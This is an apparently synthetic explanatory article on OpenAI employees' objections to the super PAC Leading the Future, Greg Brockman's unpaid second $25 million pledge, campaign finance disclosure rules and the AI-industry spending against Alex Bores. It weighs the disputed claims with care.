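# OpenAI employees' objections to the super PAC Leading the Future and Greg Brockman's withheld second $25 million

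## August 2025 to January 2026: the super PAC and the $50 million pledge

In June 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, told staff that he and his wife Anna had no plans to give more money to Leading the Future (LTF), a political committee that opposes strict regulation of artificial intelligence. The couple had given $25 million, half of what the committee said they would give. Why they stopped there is disputed. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) credits employees who objected to the company's ties with the group, but the second $25 million was already more than two months late when Brockman wrote to staff.

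The argument depends a good deal on the difference between money a committee has received and money someone has pledged to it. American election law requires public disclosure of contributions received but mostly doesn't cover pledges.

### What a super PAC has to disclose

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. According to *Registering as a Super PAC*, from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), individuals, companies, unions and other committees may give a super PAC as much as they like, but it may not contribute to federal candidates in cash or in kind, or coordinate its advertising with them. It can spend $10 million on advertisements attacking a member of Congress, for example, but it can't plan them with the challenger's campaign. It must also name its donors in regular public reports to the FEC.

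A nonprofit advocacy group falls under tax law instead. The usual form is the 501(c)(4), or "social welfare" organization, named after a section of the tax code. The IRS, the federal tax agency, lets such a group do some campaigning for or against candidates, as long as politics is not its primary activity. The group can also generally keep its donors' names from the public, according to *Exempt Organizations*, an archived IRS page, which makes an exception for political organizations. *Treasury and IRS Finalize Donor Disclosure Rollback*, from the law firm Steptoe, describes rules under which these groups tell the IRS the size of each large gift every year but not the giver's name, which they keep in their own files.

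Political operations often run a super PAC and a nonprofit side by side. A rich donor who doesn't want to be publicly named can then give to the nonprofit instead of the super PAC, which lists its donors in its reports.

Committees' reports to the FEC also leave out pledges. The FEC's *Date of receipt is the date for reporting* (2016) explains that committees report a contribution under the date they receive it. In its advice to candidates' campaigns, the FEC gives the example of a year-end report, which covers only contributions received by December 31. A promise to pay the next spring isn't included. If the donor then decides not to pay, nobody has to file anything, and the only sign in the reports is that the committee's total doesn't rise.

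### The launch

LTF launched publicly on August 25, 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz Backs $100 Million Pro-AI Political Push* (2025) described a network of political committees that would fight AI regulation they considered unnecessary. Its backers included the Silicon Valley venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the Brockmans, the AI search company Perplexity, and the investor Ron Conway. The launch announcement, reprinted in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), said LTF aimed to keep the United States ahead of the world in AI and to become the industry's "political and policy center of gravity" in state politics as well as in Washington.

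LTF's design came from the cryptocurrency industry. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) described its resemblance to Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC. Both groups combine super PACs with 501(c)(4) nonprofits. LTF's two leaders are Zac Moffatt, who runs a Republican digital firm, and Josh Vlasto, a former aide to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer who had been Fairshake's spokesman since 2023.

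Fairshake had shown that this kind of money could influence elections. NBC News' *AI, crypto and Trump super PACs stash millions* puts 2024 spending by Fairshake and two allied groups at $290 million, though that total may count some money twice because it passed from one committee to another. The groups helped a Republican, Bernie Moreno, unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, and they opposed the Democrat Katie Porter in California. They also backed two Democrats who won Senate seats, Ruben Gallego and Elissa Slotkin. They chose candidates by their attitude to the industry, with little regard for party. Presumably they hoped that legislators who never faced the advertisements would notice them too.

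According to Moore, Conway, a Fairshake donor and major giver to Democrats, broke with the group in 2024 in an angry email over its $12 million of advertising for Brown's opponent. A year later he was backing Leading the Future alongside the venture capitalists who had received his email.

LTF wanted Congress to pass federal preemption, a national law that would stop states from making or enforcing their own AI rules. It argued, as Andreessen Horowitz long had, that companies cannot sensibly build products under a patchwork of state laws. That is a real complaint, but the effect of preemption depends on whether the national law replaces the state rules with comparable ones or mostly just removes them. LTF also campaigned on the issue in individual races, and in 2026 it spent millions against Alex Bores, the sponsor of an AI safety law in New York.

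Leading the Future had a nonprofit for lobbying, Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) that does not have to name its donors. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported in October that the nonprofit would run issue advertisements for federal rather than state regulation while the super PAC concentrated on the midterm races. In November, the super PAC launched a $10 million campaign for a national policy that would override state laws. Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025), a repost of a CNBC story, quoted Nathan Leamer, Build American AI's executive director, on the public's desire for a single national approach.

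It is hard to say who paid for that campaign. Leading the Future's first FEC report, *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), lists about $11 million of spending up to the end of 2025. On December 15, the super PAC gave $5 million each to two affiliated super PACs, American Mission and Think Big. It also spent about $540,000 on consultants, lawyers, pollsters and other running costs, and gave $500,000 to Build American AI. So most of the campaign's $10 million for advertising either came from people whose names are not public or was paid out after the new year.

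### The pledge and the payments

According to LTF, Greg and Anna Brockman would give it $50 million: $25 million in 2025 and another $25 million in 2026. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reports that LTF told *The New York Times* in February 2026 that the second payment would arrive in the first quarter of that year.

These terms come from LTF, the recipient. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, likewise cites LTF, not the Brockmans, as the source for the $50 million pledge. It is therefore unclear how firm the pledge was. Outsiders could not easily tell a signed commitment from a hopeful figure that fundraisers gave to reporters. LTF reported to the FEC that it was owed no debts at the end of 2025, so it had not recorded any unpaid part of the couple's pledge as a debt.

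The first half of the pledge is much better documented. LTF reported two contributions on September 12, 2025, of $12.5 million from Greg Brockman and $12.5 million from Anna Brockman. Andreessen Horowitz had given $25 million on August 22, three days before the launch, and LTF attributed half to each of the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Perplexity gave $100,000 the same day. Apart from some bank interest, LTF took in nothing else that year, so the Brockmans accounted for almost exactly half of its contributions.

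The donor list is short given the publicity. LTF had announced more than $100 million but had received only $25.1 million by the day of the launch and $50.3 million by December 31. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, reported that the committee claimed $70 million in cash at the start of 2026 and named Conway and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, among its main donors. Neither man is in the filing. The cash in the filing was $39.3 million, or $49.6 million with the affiliated groups that Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) included. The remaining $20 million or so could have been pledges or money held by the nonprofit. The public reports don't show which, so there is reason for some caution about every LTF figure that was not reported to the FEC, including the Brockmans' $50 million.

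The next report covered the quarter in which the second payment was due. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which compiles the filings, gives these running totals by donor:

| Donor | By December 31, 2025 | By March 31, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | $12.5 million | $25 million |
| Ben Horowitz | $12.5 million | $25 million |
| Greg Brockman | $12.5 million | $12.5 million |
| Anna Brockman | $12.5 million | $12.5 million |
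| Perplexity | $0.1 million | $0.1 million |
| All receipts, with interest | $50.3 million | $75.5 million |

Andreessen and Horowitz doubled their contributions in those three months. The Brockmans added nothing, and their share of the total fell from half to a third. Nobody announced a change of plan. This timing makes it harder to explain the missing $25 million entirely by an argument with employees in June. There may have been earlier pressure, or the payment may only have been delayed as of March and refused later.

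The couple's gift to LTF was one of two very large political donations they made in 2025. They also gave $25 million, again in equal halves, to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. That money was never part of the $50 million pledge. Brockman explained himself in an interview with *Wired*, which Gizmodo's *OpenAI President Defends Trump Donations, Refuses to Comment on ICE* summarized. He said he sees himself as an apolitical founder and wants the government to support a technology that is getting bad press. He described making AI benefit everyone as "the most important thing."

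No other OpenAI leader gave nearly as much. Chief executive Sam Altman's largest 2025 contribution was $7,000, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*, which drew on FEC records.

### OpenAI's part in it

Brockman co-founded OpenAI and is its president, and from the start people had trouble telling his money from the company's. The summary at the top of Moore's article, published the day after the launch, listed OpenAI among the funders, although the article itself named only Brockman. Two other executives matter to the dispute. Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, is in charge of the company's policy and political work. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave employees an early look at OpenAI's public statement about LTF on June 1, 2026.

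Lehane's involvement, part of which is undisputed, is the main reason the separation looked doubtful. An OpenAI spokesperson told Transformer, a publication that covers the politics of AI, that Lehane "was consulted when the PAC was getting stood up" in 2025 and had no current role. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* says the advice covered the whole structure: the super PAC, its partisan affiliates and Build American AI. Lehane has also said he advised Brockman on his political spending, though only "in a very general way."

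Beyond that, the evidence is thinner. Transformer reported that people in AI policy circles believe Lehane picked Vlasto to co-lead LTF. OpenAI and LTF declined to address the claim when Transformer asked. Their failure to deny it is suggestive, but it is still a rumor. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group hostile to the super PAC, calls LTF Lehane's "brainchild" and says he and Vlasto had worked together on Fairshake. If they had, it would be more plausible that Lehane picked Vlasto, but it wouldn't show that Lehane ran anything after the launch.

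OpenAI wrote in its June 1 statement, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), that it had made no donations to any super PAC, that the Brockmans' support for LTF was personal, and that it neither directed LTF's activities nor had "visibility into their operations." LTF's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told Transformer that neither the super PAC nor any affiliate had ever received OpenAI funding, and that Moffatt and Vlasto alone made the decisions.

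But in a text message to Transformer on May 3, 2026, Leamer had written that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them." Asked later how the work was divided, he replied that the corporate funders "all have a say" but dealt directly with Moffatt and Vlasto, whose super PAC funded his group. He may have said "OpenAI" to mean its president, Brockman, which would make his message consistent with the denials. If so, a senior figure in the operation thought of Brockman's personal gift as OpenAI's, and of OpenAI as entitled to a say.

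The super PAC's 2025 filing supports OpenAI's denial about that group, listing the company only as Greg Brockman's employer. Outsiders cannot check the denial about Build American AI. The spokesperson also told Transformer that the Brockmans had not donated to the nonprofit. That may well be true of direct gifts, but LTF sent Build American AI $500,000 on October 9, 2025, less than a month after the couple's $25 million arrived, from an account where about half the money had come from them.

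## February to May 2026: the first complaints from staff

In May 2026, some OpenAI employees pressed Lehane at a tense meeting to clarify the company's relationship with LTF, according to one unnamed employee who spoke to Transformer. The same employee said staff had been raising concerns with Lehane's global affairs team for weeks. The account relies on this one source and doesn't give the meeting's exact date, the number of people who attended or Lehane's answers.

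Besides LTF, employees complained about OpenAI's own policy positions. They were disappointed that the company supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. In the following weeks, OpenAI dropped its support for that bill and endorsed a much stronger one, SB 315. The timing is consistent with staff having had some influence, though OpenAI may have had other reasons. Lehane was by then promoting "reverse federalism," in which state laws serve as the model for a national standard.

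Staff asked Lehane to explain OpenAI's ties to Leading the Future, possibly because he could help change the company's position on a bill but couldn't take back the Brockmans' $25 million.

*The Wall Street Journal* reported that employees had criticized Brockman's donation as an attempt by OpenAI's leadership to block AI regulation. Stan, who summarizes the *Journal*'s story, doesn't say when they made the criticism or how many of them shared it. February is a plausible starting point, because a public boycott over Brockman's giving began that month, but the criticism could also date from the spring. OpenAI has always rejected the view that its leadership was behind the gift.

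### The Trump donation and QuitGPT

The boycott had more to do with President Trump than with LTF. A filing covering July 1 to December 22, 2025 disclosed the Brockmans' $25 million gift to MAGA Inc. Everything PR News' *Does ChatGPT Donate to Trump?* (2026) puts MAGA Inc.'s receipts for that period at about $102 million, nearly a quarter of it from the couple. The next largest donor, the company behind the cryptocurrency exchange Crypto.com, gave $20 million. The Brockmans made their gift on September 12, eight days after Greg Brockman attended a White House dinner with other AI executives.

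Critics had some reason to consider the two gifts together. *OpenAI's president is a Trump mega-donor* pointed out that the Trump administration was backing the AI industry and trying to weaken state AI rules. LTF wanted Congress to override those rules.

The activist Katie Miller, who is married to Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, called OpenAI "Woke AI" after it hired a former adviser to Hillary Clinton. The Decoder's *OpenAI CMO responds to "Woke AI" accusations* describes how Kate Rouch, OpenAI's head of marketing, answered on X by citing Brockman's $25 million Trump donation. Her reply made it harder to accept OpenAI's claim that the donation had nothing to do with the company.

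The QuitGPT campaign began in early February 2026. Its organizers urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions and delete the app. They cited the Brockmans' donations and the government's use of OpenAI's technology, including a ChatGPT-based tool that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) listed for screening résumés. The actor Mark Ruffalo helped promote the campaign. On February 27 OpenAI announced an agreement with the Defense Department, and on March 3 demonstrators gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters.

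The donations are in FEC filings, and news outlets covered the protest, but the figures for the boycott's size come only from its organizers. They reported 700,000 pledges by mid-February and later more than 2.5 million participants, though the second figure includes people who only shared news of the boycott. Even if all of them had canceled, they would have been under 0.3% of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users. OpenAI has published no cancellation figures. Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, gained many new app users in early March, but it was also in the news then for a dispute with the Defense Department.

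The complaints inside OpenAI that the *Journal* and Transformer reported were about AI regulation and LTF. Neither Stan's summary nor Transformer's article mentions staff objecting to the Trump gift, so they don't show that the boycott set off the complaints. The boycott may well have made employees pay more attention to where Brockman's money went.

### Paid influencers and anonymous accounts

LTF's methods were a separate problem. The journalist Taylor Lorenz uncovered a campaign linked to LTF that paid social media influencers to spread anti-China messages. She reported that the agency hired for the campaign said it answered directly to Vlasto, one of LTF's two leaders.

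Lorenz and the Midas Project, a group that campaigns for more accountability at AI companies, also exposed several anonymous "sock puppet" accounts on X that used invented identities. Build American AI, LTF's nonprofit, admitted that one of its outside vendors ran them. The admission doesn't establish whether anyone at the nonprofit had asked for the accounts. It came a few days after June 1, so employees couldn't have brought it up in May.

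By this time, even Lehane, the OpenAI executive who had advised on setting up LTF, was publicly distancing himself from its methods. He told the news service WP Intelligence that OpenAI wasn't "so much into the tactics."

### The campaign against Alex Bores

LTF's best-known target was Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member and former computer engineer. He was running in the June 23 Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District, which covers upper and midtown Manhattan. The sitting congressman, Jerry Nadler, was retiring, and because the district is one of the most Democratic in the country, the primary winner would almost certainly take his seat.

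Bores had led the effort to pass New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) describes the law as among the most sweeping attempts by any state to control the technology. It requires major AI companies to file reports on their safeguards against "catastrophic" risks, defined as those that could injure more than 50 people. Examples include an AI system helping someone engineer a new virus or causing a nuclear plant to melt down. Trump's proposed national framework would cancel such laws.

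LTF opposed Bores's original bill but accepted the weaker version that became law, and by June 2026 it had endorsed the act. It nevertheless kept spending against Bores.

One explanation is that LTF cared more about other politicians than about Bores. Its stated mission, quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), is to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI, along with "those who support that agenda." Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, that he thought LTF was warning politicians it would come after them if they pushed for AI regulation without the industry's input. For that purpose, it matters little whether LTF finds the final law acceptable.

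Bores's campaign made the same charge in stronger terms. Its fundraising appeal, quoted in a supporter's post titled *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, claimed that LTF's founders had publicly said they wanted to "make an example" of him and had pledged $10 million to defeat him. LTF explained its opposition by saying that it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead, and that Bores's views are extreme. It also called him the only candidate in the race who was bought and paid for, because groups with money from Anthropic were backing him.

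LTF's side ran advertisements attacking Bores for having worked at Palantir, though he said he had quit over its immigration enforcement work. In the post, the supporter emphasizes the hypocrisy and calls LTF "a PAC sponsored by Palantir," but its backer was Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder, not the company. The supporter's complaint that the attacks avoided the subject of AI is better founded. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns from the midterms and found that those funded by the AI industry often didn't mention AI, whichever side paid for them.

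#### Who spent what

The most repeated figure, $21.3 million, comes from *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). It combines what two opposed networks, LTF's and Public First, spent for and against Bores, but is easy to misread as LTF's spending against him alone. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, helped create Public First to counter LTF.

A wider count, which includes other groups that backed Bores, comes to $27.41 million. AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* divides it into $19.26 million for him and $8.15 million from LTF against him, a ratio of more than two to one. If LTF's share is the same in both counts, Public First spent around $13 million and other supporters about $6 million.

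LTF correctly predicted that Anthropic and its allies would spend millions on Bores, but it also helped cause that spending. LTF had been running attack ads since December 2025, according to The Verge (2026), while Bores's campaign bought its first ad only on May 11. The cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, an Anthropic investor who pledged about $3.5 million to help Bores, said he got involved because of the threats against candidates who favored regulation.

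The Verge estimated LTF's spending on the race at $2.4 million in reports available in May, and by June 17 Brown and colleagues put it at $7.6 million. So when employees met Lehane in May and complained about LTF, most of its spending against Bores was probably still to come.

It is fair to say the Brockmans indirectly helped pay for those ads, although nobody can trace particular dollars from them to a particular ad. LTF's affiliate Think Big, which targets Democratic voters, ran the campaign against Bores. LTF transferred $5 million to Think Big in December, the month the attacks began, when the Brockmans still accounted for half of LTF's contributions.

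#### A fight between two companies

People in the race readily talked about LTF's money as OpenAI's, which must have bothered OpenAI's staff. Larsen blamed "OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates." Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family who was also running, told Bores at a debate that he was caught in a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

The comparison was unfair to OpenAI in one way, because OpenAI said it had given LTF nothing, while Anthropic, as a company, had openly given $20 million to Carson's side by June. Carson said he had raised $30 million elsewhere first, and Sledge notes that Anthropic barred the use of its donations on elections. But voters and candidates had little reason to care whether a donation came from a company or its president, especially when he was among the super PAC's largest donors.

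Even employees who accepted that Brockman could spend his money as he liked had a practical reason to object. Those who supported AI safety laws could find that candidates and donors assumed OpenAI opposed such laws.

#### The result

Bores lost to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, 39.1% to 35%. The result was hardly a win for LTF, since Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers. Before the vote, Carson had said his side would "win either way." On election night, Lasher told the "two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them.

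Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode AI, argued that the attacks had backfired. He told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before LTF got involved and that the backlash had carried him to within a few thousand votes of a seat (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). Bores later told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI" (Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026).

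Calvin's theory has some merit. The Verge was already calling Bores a front-runner in May, when he had barely advertised. But Calvin advocates for the laws LTF was fighting, and the $19 million of support from Bores's allies is another possible explanation. Lasher was the expected winner and had $10 million of help from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. With so much money on several sides, we can't tell from one election how many votes LTF's ads gained or lost.

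It shows even less about whether the campaign frightened other politicians, because a legislator who quietly decides not to write an AI bill leaves no evidence. At least one politician wasn't scared off. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who had defied White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, won a state Senate race the same day.

The result also came twelve days after Brockman told staff he had no plans to give more, so it can't explain his decision.

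### Brockman's defense and the missed payment

Brockman said he and his wife got into politics that year because they wanted policies that help American companies innovate and that get officials and the tech industry talking constructively, according to Everything PR News. He told *Wired* he was donating more because public opinion was turning against AI, Gizmodo reported.

Public worry about AI is a weak argument for LTF in particular. Gizmodo cites a Pew survey from September 2025 in which 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high. Stronger safety laws might reassure these people, and LTF was spending millions against a politician who had written such a law.

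*Wired* also asked Brockman about Renee Good and Alex Pretti, whom federal agents had killed in Minneapolis in January. Brockman, whose donations were helping to inspire a boycott, didn't address the killings directly. He called AI "a uniting technology" that could be bigger than the country's divisions.

In February, LTF told *The New York Times* that it still expected Brockman's second payment in the first quarter. He had not made the payment when the quarter ended on March 31.

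If LTF was telling the *Times* what it really expected, something changed after its February statement. The gift to MAGA Inc. was already public by then, so that news alone hadn't led the couple to call off the payment, or at least they hadn't told LTF. In the weeks before the deadline, the boycott grew and demonstrators gathered outside OpenAI's offices, which might have made the couple hesitate. They might also have had private reasons to wait, such as taxes, cash flow or a disagreement with LTF.

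The May meeting happened too late to explain why the payment missed its date. Only complaints made before April could explain that, and the least is known about those. What staff said in May could still have contributed to a decision to cancel the payment.

In a May interview, Brockman said he didn't agree with all of LTF's spending decisions, the *Journal* reported. Stan's summary doesn't identify those decisions, but the press reported in the fall that Brockman had private doubts about the campaign against Bores.

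## June 1 to 11, 2026: the Slack thread

On Monday, June 1, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave employees a preview of a blog post about the company's politics. Staff discussed it on the company's Slack. The thread ran until June 11, when Brockman joined and said he had no plans to give Leading the Future more money.

Most of what the public knows about the thread comes from Lovely, a freelance reporter whose Semafor story opens with Kwon's preview. By agreement he paraphrased the employees' posts, so their exact words are not public. Brockman's message is better documented, because *The New York Times* also obtained it and Stan reproduces the wording. A short Arabic article from the United Arab Emirates, الإمارات اليوم's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك"* (2026), describes the same warnings from staff and the same concession from management, but it can't confirm Semafor's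 story because it only summarizes it.

Lovely had publicly criticized OpenAI's leaders before he published the messages. In September he argued in his newsletter, Obsolete, that they wanted to kill regulation by any means necessary, and that they kept some distance from the dirty tricks so their own staff wouldn't feel responsible. OpenAI's support for SB 315, a strong Illinois safety bill, is evidence against the claim that its leaders wanted to kill regulation. Lovely's opinions are a reason to read the messages separately from his headline claim that employees forced Brockman to back down, but not a reason to doubt that the messages are real.

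### What OpenAI published on June 1

The post covered OpenAI's political spending, its employees' politics and outside groups. OpenAI wrote that it had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns and had no employee-funded PAC. Many companies run such PACs, which collect voluntary donations from staff, because federal law bars companies from giving their own money to candidates for Congress. OpenAI promised to be transparent if its approach changed.

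That list leaves out nonprofits. Build American AI, LTF's advocacy arm, is not a super PAC, a candidate or a campaign, so the post's statements about donations would have been true even if OpenAI had given it millions. There is no sign that OpenAI chose the wording for this reason. According to Obsolete, a spokesperson told *Wired* in May that the company had given neither LTF nor Build American AI "funding or any other support." But the post didn't repeat that denial, and ten days later Build American AI caused the trouble.

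OpenAI wrote that employees were free to donate to or advise candidates and political organizations, and that they spoke only for themselves when they did. It admitted that this "can raise questions about what OpenAI believes." It then named Greg and Anna Brockman as supporters of LTF in a personal capacity. Brockman had said much the same publicly on May 28, Gizmodo reported, after a statement by Build American AI on the Illinois bill drew new attention to his donations.

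The post did not name Chris Lehane, the policy chief who had advised on setting up LTF, though its mention of "advice" may have been meant to cover him. It is hard to see what was private about his advice, compared with that of an engineer who helps a city council candidate at weekends, because Lehane runs OpenAI's political work and LTF campaigns on the company's issues.

OpenAI's strongest sentence was "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views." It added that groups campaigning on AI should be honest about whom they represent and avoid astroturfing (faking grassroots support).

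Readers could easily connect the post to astroturfing by LTF, though it made no such accusation. Taylor Lorenz had learned of the campaign to pay influencers because someone offered her money to join it. The deals included $5,000 per TikTok video. A week before her article appeared in May, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project had caught Build American AI paying a contractor that used AI "journalists" to smear the industry's critics. LTF replied that it had dropped an outside vendor that had used the service without LTF's knowledge.

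The anonymous X accounts that Lorenz and Johnston later connected to the nonprofit included two that posed as opponents, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer." The second pretended to be an AI critic and used violent language. It posted a picture of an assault rifle two weeks before an attack on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and in another post compared him to a caterpillar that murders insects. A few days after June 1, the nonprofit again blamed a vendor. An account linked to an offshoot of the super PAC that OpenAI's president had helped fund was thus publishing menacing posts about OpenAI's chief executive, and some staff understandably wanted more distance.

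Some of them thought the post provided it. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said publicly that he was happy with the statement and personally disliked a lot of what he had heard about LTF. Transformer reported that Shantanu Jain, another technical researcher, was pleased to have something to show congressional staff.

Jain's remark fits a complaint by Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon had written that equating LTF with the company's policy team was a mistake, since the two had "entirely opposite views on certain issues." Kasten replied that people in Washington believed LTF really spoke for OpenAI. He said congressional offices routinely described LTF's positions as OpenAI's because OpenAI's top executives funded the super PAC. This is one man's impression, and he didn't name any offices. But if he is even roughly right, a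 paragraph in a blog post was unlikely to change the minds of congressional aides who had drawn their conclusions from a $25 million donation.

### What the employees argued

The argument with the most visible support in Lovely's account was an employee's warning that aggressive politics could drive researchers to Anthropic and slow OpenAI's work on self-improving AI. Twenty-four colleagues added an "agree" reaction.

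Self-improving AI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems that do AI research and help build better versions of themselves. Many people at the leading companies think that whoever builds it first will pull ahead quickly, because each improvement speeds up the next. If that is right, losing a few important researchers at the wrong moment could do a company much more harm than the expense of hiring new ones.

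The argument holds only if researchers care enough about LTF's politics to leave, blame OpenAI for those politics, and have somewhere better to go. The last condition is the easiest to meet, because Anthropic had given $20 million to the other side of the same political fight. A researcher who hated LTF could move to a company that was funding its opponents, though one who simply disliked tech money in elections would have had less reason to move. Kasten's remark is some evidence that people blamed OpenAI for LTF.

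It is harder to know whether researchers cared enough to quit. The employee was making a prediction, and the reactions show that colleagues found it plausible, not that anyone left. Twenty-four reactions is also a small number at a company with thousands of employees. But Slack shows who left each reaction, so these people were willing to put their names to a complaint about their president's political spending. Employees who agreed but didn't react could easily have outnumbered them. Still, the reactions are not enough to support the "overwhelming anger" that الإمارات اليوم described.

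Employees also argued that the connection with LTF was hurting OpenAI's brand and making it harder to keep senior researchers. This argument doesn't depend on any theory about self-improving AI, since a company with a bad reputation has trouble hiring and selling, and senior researchers are the people rivals most want to poach. Lovely, writing from outside the company, made the same point in Obsolete, saying that AI researchers have a lot of leverage over their employers because they are scarce.

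Both arguments are about what was good for OpenAI, so someone who agreed with LTF that state AI laws were a menace could have accepted either. Elsewhere, employees also objected that LTF was wrong to try to stop laws the public needed. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that they had criticized Brockman's donation as an attempt to block regulation, and Wolfe's dislike of LTF was plainly about the group itself.

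The two kinds of objection are connected, because researchers would only leave over LTF's politics if they thought those politics were bad. But it made sense to lead with the company's interest. An executive who thinks his staff are wrong about AI regulation still doesn't want them to join Anthropic. The argument about self-improving AI seems especially well chosen for management, since an employee mainly concerned about safety might be glad if that work slowed down.

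But if the problem with LTF is that it makes OpenAI look bad, OpenAI can fix the problem just by looking less connected to it. Nobody has to change what LTF does or say that attacking candidates for writing safety laws was wrong.

### Kwon's reply

Kwon answered on June 2. According to Lovely, he conceded that LTF had done some damage to OpenAI's reputation, pointed out that Brockman had supplied only a fraction of the super PAC's money, and declined to speak for Brockman. He also used the phrase "accountability in action."

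A day earlier, OpenAI had told the public only that employees' donations could raise questions about its views. Now one of its most senior executives told staff that the damage was real. This concession matters most because employees no longer had to prove that LTF was a problem for the company and could move on to what anyone would do about it.

Kwon was right about the fraction, but it was a large one, roughly a third of the $75 million raised, as The Tech Oversight Project pointed out. If the couple had made the second payment on time, they would have given half, or $50 million out of about $100 million.

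By June 11, LTF and its affiliates had spent a little over $18 million on campaign advertising, according to Transformer. The Brockmans' $25 million would have covered all of that spending.

The employees were worried that people associated LTF with OpenAI. People did so because OpenAI's president was a donor, so the size of his share doesn't address that worry. If Brockman had given 5% of the money, a congressional aide would still have had a reason to treat LTF's wishes as the company's. His share matters more for how responsible he was for LTF's conduct.

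Kwon's refusal to speak for Brockman followed from the company's position that the donation was private. On that view, an OpenAI executive shouldn't explain it, let alone promise that it wouldn't happen again. The rule has some merit because it protects junior staff as well as presidents. Employees who wanted to fund LTF's opponents, as some did in July, relied on the same freedom.

But Brockman himself had told *Wired* in February that his political donations served OpenAI's mission. Theodore Schleifer, who covers political money for *The New York Times*, said in remarks quoted in Obsolete that companies like executives to give in a "personal capacity" because the company can disown the gift if it becomes embarrassing and take credit for it when that is useful. This explains why outsiders gave so little weight to the distinction between Brockman's donations and OpenAI's, though it doesn't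 show that OpenAI ever took credit for LTF.

Kwon, a senior executive, had given employees a written answer within a day, which is more than most companies would give them. But he did not control the money. Staff needed to know whether Brockman would keep funding LTF, and only the Brockmans could tell them. Brockman didn't post in the thread for another nine days.

### The policy agenda of June 3

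The next day OpenAI published a long list of its policy positions. This was a better answer to employees who cared about the substance of AI regulation, since it let them compare the company's views with LTF's.

OpenAI (2026) supported three state laws and bills on the safety of the most advanced models: SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. It praised them for requiring public reports on catastrophic risks and safety incidents, protecting whistleblowers, and holding developers accountable if they fail to meet their safety duties. LTF was then spending millions to defeat Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act.

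OpenAI also wanted Congress to pass a national framework requiring the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body, to evaluate the most capable models and build up a field of independent assessors. CAISI would also prioritize tracking progress toward recursive self-improvement. Two days earlier, OpenAI employees had discussed how to avoid slowing that work down.

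OpenAI's proposal was stronger than the White House's. On June 2, President Trump had signed an order under which companies could voluntarily let the government look at new models up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. But OpenAI's wording would put a duty on the agency, and it left open whether a company could refuse to hand over its model.

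OpenAI supported preemption, the issue LTF had campaigned on, but with two limits. The national framework has to be in place first, and it would then override only state laws that "seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks." State rules on other subjects, such as children's safety or data centers' electricity bills, would presumably survive. California's law would stay in force until Congress passed a replacement.

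OpenAI and LTF disagreed less about the goal than Roon's remark suggests, since both ultimately wanted one national standard. How far apart they were depends on what would count as a "comprehensive" framework, which OpenAI didn't define. OpenAI's position would end up close to the one LTF promoted in its $10 million campaign in 2025 if a weak federal law qualified, but far from it if the law had to be at least as strict as SB 315.

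OpenAI and Build American AI differed more clearly over audits. On May 28, Build American AI supported the Illinois bill but criticized its requirement that outside auditors examine the most advanced models, because it feared the audits would become politicized or ineffective. OpenAI endorsed the bill and asked in its agenda for more independent assessment.

The agenda contains nothing about super PACs or executives' donations. In its passage on elections, OpenAI supported bans on AI-generated content designed to mislead voters, along with disclosure rules for some AI-generated political ads. An employee who disliked the Brockmans' gift could have agreed with the whole agenda and still had the same complaint as on June 1.

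### Who funded Build American AI

On June 11 Transformer published an article in which Nathan Leamer, Build American AI's executive director, named OpenAI as one of his four funders. The article came up in the thread that day. Brockman posted there for the first time about an hour later, according to Lovely.

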